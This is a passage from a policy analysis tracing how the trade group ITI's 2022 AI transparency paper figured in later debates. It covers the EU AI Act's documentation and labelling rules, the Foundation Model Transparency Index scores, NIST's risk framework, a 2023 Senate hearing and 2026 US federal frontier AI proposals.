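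Trade associations thought the Code demanded too much. CCIA Europe's *AI Act* (2025), a statement from a technology trade group, called it a "disproportionate burden" on AI providers. In May 2025, ITI and nine other associations had asked for a "significantly simpler, less prescriptive" text in EuroISPA's *Putting Simplification into Action* (2025). They objected, for example, to compulsory outside involvement in risk assessments, complex reporting, copyright measures and unclear effects on downstream providers, but not to model documentation as such. When the final version came out, an ITI policy director told Andrews's publication only that companies would have to decide whether it was workable, and asked for clear guidelines and enough time. BSA (2025) welcomed better protection of trade secrets, and Benifei said that developers had "obtained important concessions".

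The ODI is right that researchers and journalists, who have no contract with a developer, can't get the documentation any other way. But sending the answers about bias to the vendor as well as the authorities would probably help the job applicant more. She is unlikely to read a model's documentation, while the vendor could use it to decide what to test.

Article 53 has applied since 2 August 2025. The Commission has been able to enforce it for new models since August 2026 and can enforce it for older ones from August 2027, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). Article 50 began to apply on 2 August 2026, as the lawyers Massa, Grech and Scicluna note. Generative systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to add machine-readable marks, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026).

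In the hiring example, the model developer already has to give information to the vendor, but the Act doesn't require the vendor to inform the supermarket until December 2027. Until then, the supermarket has to get the information it needs by contract, which is how ITI would have handled disclosure along the whole chain.

### What developers publish without detailed mandates

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) offers the best evidence of what developers disclose when the law doesn't specify what they must. It scored 13 companies out of 100 on what they disclosed about their main models. The indicators cover the resources used to build a model, the model and its release, and its use and effects afterwards. For example, a company could earn a point by naming its five largest sources of licensed data. Seven companies submitted their own reports,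 and the researchers compiled the other six, according to Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers*.

The average score was about 40, down from 58 in 2024 and close to the 2023 average of 37. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Seven companies in the middle, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, averaged 36.

Part of the fall comes from changes in the Index. The researchers rewrote the indicators for 2025 and scored Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time. Some companies also became more secretive. AI21 Labs, one of the highest scorers, disclosed in 2024 how much computing power and energy it used for training, but did not in 2025.

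Companies revealed least about training data, computing power, and how people use their models and what effects this has. They said more about evaluations, but often not enough for others to repeat the tests. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests, which matters because a model can do well on questions it has already seen. A vendor choosing a model for use in hiring would struggle to judge it from such results.

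Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* gives ITI some support on one point. The four companies that sell mainly to businesses earned around five times as many points on average as the rest for transparency about the resources behind their models. Business customers may be asking for this information and getting it. However, Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* attributes the differences mainly to how much each company chooses to prioritise transparency, not to industry-wide incentives. The Index also counts only public information, so a developer with a low score may still tell paying customers more in private.

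The scores can't show whether the Code works, because all 13 models came out before Article 53 took effect. Signatories scored slightly higher than other companies, but mostly because they disclosed more about matters such as usage policies, not training data. Rishi Bommasani, one of the Index's lead researchers, was also vice-chair of the group that drafted the Code's transparency chapter.

For *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, researchers checked 39 models against 21 questions about the documentation that the AI Act requires. The average score was a more encouraging 64%, but it isn't comparable with the earlier average because the questions differ and the ten best models in *MÖVE* all have weights that anyone can download. The highest score, 38 out of 42, went to Apertus 70B, a Swiss model whose makers designed it with the Act in mind. So a developer that plans for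 documentation from the start can supply nearly all of it, at least for an open model.

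## How ITI used the paper in policy debates

ITI has cited its transparency paper in at least three submissions to US government bodies: comments to NIST in 2022, testimony to a Senate subcommittee in 2023 and the February 2024 letter to NIST. Later statements repeat some of the paper's arguments without naming it. Neither a citation nor similar wording proves influence, because governments hear the same requests from many companies and associations. It would be better evidence if a government changed a text after ITI asked for that particular change.

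### NIST's risk management framework, 2022

NIST released the second draft of its AI Risk Management Framework in August 2022 and invited comments. ITI made twelve recommendations and used the paper in the fourth. NIST's draft treated designers, developers and deployers as separate roles. ITI thought this suggested that designers and developers have more control over the effects of a general-purpose system than they do. It asked NIST either to reduce the roles to two, developer and deployer, or to make clear that deployers have more control. It repeated the paper's definitions of both terms and cited the paper in a footnote.

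ITI's comments also covered documentation, which the paper had not defined. ITI wrote that the field was still working out the best format for documents such as model cards, and that NIST should encourage developers to try several. It also asked NIST to discuss the limits of transparency, warning that documentation "without adhering to a reasonable standard" could be slow and costly and harm competitiveness without producing useful information. ITI did not explain what would make a standard reasonable, so a company could use this argument against almost any requirement.

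NIST published the final framework in January 2023. It contains much of what ITI asked for, but not the change based on the paper:

| ITI's request | Final framework |
|---|---|
| Reduce designers, developers and deployers to two roles | Still lists design, development and deployment separately |
| Add a separate "Respond" function for incidents | Keeps four functions, with incident response under "Manage" |
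| State that a risk nobody can measure is not necessarily high | States that it is not necessarily high or low |
| Compare AI with the human process it replaces | Calls for a human baseline |
| Encourage developers to try different transparency tools | Does so in nearly the same words |
| Discuss the limits of transparency | Says transparency measures should take account of the resources needed and of proprietary information |

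The sentence about transparency tools is the best evidence that ITI influenced an official text on transparency. ITI wanted developers "encouraged to test out different types of transparency tools". The framework encourages them to test such tools and adds that they should do so with deployers. Another commenter may have suggested the same, but the wording is close enough that ITI probably contributed. However, ITI didn't cite the paper for this point, and the framework is voluntary, so it changed nobody's legal duties.

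### The Senate hearing, September 2023

On 12 September 2023 Rob Strayer, ITI's executive vice president of policy, testified at a Senate Commerce subcommittee hearing on AI transparency. His written statement cited the paper and summarized it in about a page. He repeated the paper's definition of transparency and asked Congress to base requirements on risk, consider the audience, leave the details flexible and protect source code. He said deployers should be responsible for disclosure and developers should only have to allow it in their terms of sale.

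The testimony leaves out two important parts of the paper. It doesn't ask Congress to avoid pre-deployment requirements, and it doesn't mention the right to an explanation or review of a harmful decision, which ITI supported in the paper. Strayer added a sentence supporting "information-sharing in the value chain" between developers and deployers, but he did not ask Congress to require it.

Strayer set a stricter test for new legislation than the paper had. He argued that Congress should first review existing laws and write new rules only for a specific harm that those laws don't adequately cover. His examples included the Civil Rights Act for discrimination and the Federal Trade Commission Act for deceptive practices. These laws can punish some harms, but a rejected job applicant who doesn't know that a program ranked her has little chance of using them.

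Strayer also recalled ITI's objections to the American Data Privacy and Protection Act, a bill that would have required companies to evaluate their algorithms. In June 2022 ITI had told a House committee that the requirement could cover all algorithms and therefore many technologies besides AI. Three months later, the paper advised lawmakers to regulate "AI systems" instead of "algorithms", restating a position ITI had already taken in Congress.

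No senator challenged ITI's limits during oral questioning, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's hearing record, *The Need for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Senators asked Strayer about privacy law, Chinese semiconductors, malicious users and deepfakes. When Marsha Blackburn, the subcommittee's senior Republican, asked how companies make AI transparent, Strayer pointed to model cards. He added that lawmakers should consider whether such information is for a consumer, another business or the deployer. His answer described the deployer's role more realistically than the paper's ninth recommendation did, since a deployer has to receive information before it can disclose any.

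### A rights-based alternative

Another witness, Sam Gregory, who directs the human rights organisation WITNESS, made the main challenge to ITI's approach. He asked Congress to adopt a rights-based approach and not only a risk-based one. He argued that high-risk uses of generative AI are hard to define because the risk depends on the context. He wrote that a risk-based law also "transfer[s] a lot of responsibility to the private sector" and may leave gaps that affect the people already most at risk. He wanted foundation model developers, AI system developers and deployers to share responsibility. His proposals included mandatory documentation, testing before release, outside audits, and human rights assessments before and after release.

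ITI also refers to rights in its paper, where it calls for explanations to people whose fundamental rights a decision has harmed. The two approaches differ more over what developers must do before anyone is harmed. Gregory's examples included fake sexual images of real people, which someone can make with an ordinary image generator sold for harmless purposes. Under ITI's approach, the developer could say that it had not sold the product for a high-risk use and that a user had caused the harm. Gregory's approach would require the developer to test for such misuse before release. It would also impose costs on companies whose products turn out to do little harm, which is why ITI wants to limit mandates by risk.

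Victoria Espinel, the chief executive of BSA, a major software trade association, asked for more regulation than Strayer did. She said that NIST's voluntary framework was not enough and that Congress should require both developers and deployers to conduct impact assessments for high-risk uses. When Senator Amy Klobuchar asked whether both were responsible for reducing risks before a product's release, Espinel agreed, as long as each company's duties reflected what it knew. BSA was therefore willing to accept duties on developers that ITI's paper would have avoided.

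Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours limited government, sent a letter arguing for less regulation. He made a case against pre-deployment requirements, which Strayer had not done. He wrote that developers update some systems every week or even every day, so an audit could be obsolete before anyone finished it. He thought government should encourage transparency and explainability without rigidly mandating them.

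There was more agreement about telling people that they are dealing with AI. Espinel and Ramayya Krishnan, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, supported this at the hearing, and Gregory supported it in his written answers. ITI's support for such notices was useful but not unusual.

### What Strayer wrote afterwards

In a written question, Senator John Hickenlooper, who chaired the subcommittee, asked Strayer whether companies should tell consumers when they are interacting with generative AI. Strayer said yes, for systems with "the potential to materially deceive or influence a user's decision-making". In the 2022 paper, ITI had supported a notice for *any* AI system that interacts directly with users. ITI had therefore begun to narrow its position months before its February 2024 letter to NIST.

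ITI also took a firmer position on source code than it had in the paper. Strayer told Senator Ted Cruz that giving regulators access to it "could serve to significantly impede innovation". In the paper, ITI had accepted that there might be requests for code, provided that the authority explained who wanted it and why.

In answer to another question from Hickenlooper, Strayer wrote that some ITI companies have internal ethics boards that review AI products before they go on the market. He told Senator Peter Welch that ITI's members assess risks and impacts throughout development and deployment. These statements weaken the paper's claim that pre-deployment requirements would be difficult or impossible to implement efficiently. Legal requirements involve much of the same work as voluntary reviews, although they are more demanding because a company has to satisfy someone other than itself.

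### Bills and reports after the hearing

Klobuchar had told the witnesses that she and Senator John Thune were preparing a bill on AI risks. They introduced it in November 2023 as the Artificial Intelligence Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act, with Hickenlooper among the sponsors. It would have required deployers of "high-impact" systems, such as those that make decisions about jobs, housing or credit, to report to the Commerce Department on the systems' design and safety plans. The first report would have been due before a system was put into use, and further reports every year after that.

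The bill matched ITI's paper in focusing on serious uses and requiring deployers to report, but it did not adopt the paper's limit to deployed systems. Nothing in the hearing record suggests that the bill's sponsors took these ideas from ITI, and Espinel had also urged senators to distinguish developers from deployers. The Senate Commerce Committee approved the bill in July 2024, but it did not become law.

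The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, was studying accountability at the same time. It had requested public comments in April 2023, and Strayer listed ITI's response among the association's submissions to the government. In its nonbinding report of March 2024, NTIA reserved its strongest proposals for high-risk systems, consistent with ITI's general position. But it recommended that the government require independent audits and inspections of such systems. It also wanted more standardised disclosures, which it compared to nutrition labels on food, whereas ITI had asked lawmakers to let companies choose what to disclose. NTIA received more than 1,400 comments, and many people besides ITI supported a focus on high-risk systems, so the agreement on that point is weak evidence of ITI's influence.

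In July 2024 ITI published an AI Accountability Framework, a set of practices for developers, deployers and the integrators between them. One practice is "auditability", which ITI uses to mean keeping records of risk and impact assessments so that others can examine how an organisation managed its risks. This partly fills the gap that the 2022 paper left around documentation. An auditor looking into the supermarket's hiring tool could use the records to check whether the vendor had tested it for sex discrimination, when it did so and what it found. But unless a law or contract gives the auditor access to those records, the company can refuse to share them.

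### The EU AI Act

Strayer's answers to Cruz also describe what ITI wanted from the AI Act while the EU institutions were negotiating the final text in 2023. ITI opposed applying high-risk duties to foundation models as a class. It wanted the Act to cover a foundation model only when someone used it for a high-risk purpose, and it supported sharing responsibilities so that the company building the high-risk product could comply. This position extended the paper's argument for regulating uses to foundation models, which the paper had hardly considered.

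The final Act went against ITI on the main point, because Article 53 requires documentation from developers of general-purpose models even if no one uses them for a high-risk purpose. The Act came closer to what ITI wanted on source code. The Commission's 2021 draft already required authorities to show that they needed the code, and the final text also requires them to first find tests and documents insufficient. Many organisations lobbied on the Act, so this change can't be credited to ITI alone, much less to its 2022 paper.

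The Act's vocabulary is also weak evidence of ITI's influence. The final text replaced "user" with "deployer", the word ITI had recommended. But NIST was already using "deployer" in the draft ITI commented on in 2022, so EU legislators could have taken the term from many places.

ITI returned to these issues after the Commission drafted guidelines on the notices and labels that Article 50 requires. On 3 July, ITI signed BSA's *Joint Industry Statement* (2026) with BSA, CCIA Europe and DOT Europe. The four associations said that the draft went beyond the Act and would require too many labels. They wanted disclosure to depend on the actual risk of deception, and they asked the Commission to accept icons and menus as disclosure. They argued that too many notices would tire users and teach them to ignore the labels. The statement doesn't cite the 2022 paper, which had not made this argument.

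One of the statement's requests would weaken the protection that labels offer. The associations argued that content should not count as a deepfake if the person shown had authorised it. Consent protects that person, but viewers could still be misled. An actor could approve a realistic video of himself praising a product he has never tried, and viewers would still think he had recorded it.

The associations had a better argument about who should act first. The draft encouraged deployers to mark AI-generated content before the December 2026 deadline, even if providers had not yet given them the technical means. The associations objected that this reversed the order of responsibility in the Act. They also pointed out that a provider building on another company's model can't watermark text without access to the part of the system that generates it.

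This differs greatly from the paper's claim that only the deployer should be responsible for disclosure. In 2022 ITI wanted to spare developers that responsibility because they couldn't foresee every use. By 2026 it was defending deployers and smaller providers because they depended on technology that other companies controlled. The joint statement did not ask the Commission to shift responsibility for the chatbot notice from providers to deployers. Guidelines could not have made that change, because they interpret the Act without amending it.

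### Federal proposals in 2026

In the United States, the debate had moved to the most capable models. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* describes the draft's transparency mandates, independent audits and security tests for frontier systems. Insurance Journal (2026) reported that ITI praised the draft and called for a national standard. Public Citizen, a consumer group, complained that the draft would leave most oversight to a federal government that had repeatedly failed to pass meaningful protections, and that it did not address discrimination in employment or housing.

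ITI praised the draft, though it may not have supported every part of it. The draft included a duty to disclose catastrophic risks, and the paper had proposed nothing like that. The draft also did little for a job applicant rejected by a hiring program, because that harm isn't catastrophic.

A week later, in ITI's testimony to the Senate banking committee, Flynn asked Congress to give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation a permanent legal basis and more money. The centre, part of the Commerce Department, assesses what frontier models can do and develops security standards. Flynn also praised a new executive order on AI and cybersecurity as "constructive" and "pro-innovation". But he warned that rules for AI models would also affect cloud companies and chipmakers, and asked Congress to take these effects into account.

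By late 2026 the three leading developers had each published a plan for federal legislation, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*. ITI announced its own proposal on 7 December in *ITI Outlines New Federal Frontier AI Safety Framework* (ITI, 2026), which offers the incoming Congress "a unified regulatory approach" to frontier AI. This focus on frontier AI is a change from 2022, when ITI wanted lawmakers to regulate the uses of AI and hardly mentioned the most powerful models as a separate concern.
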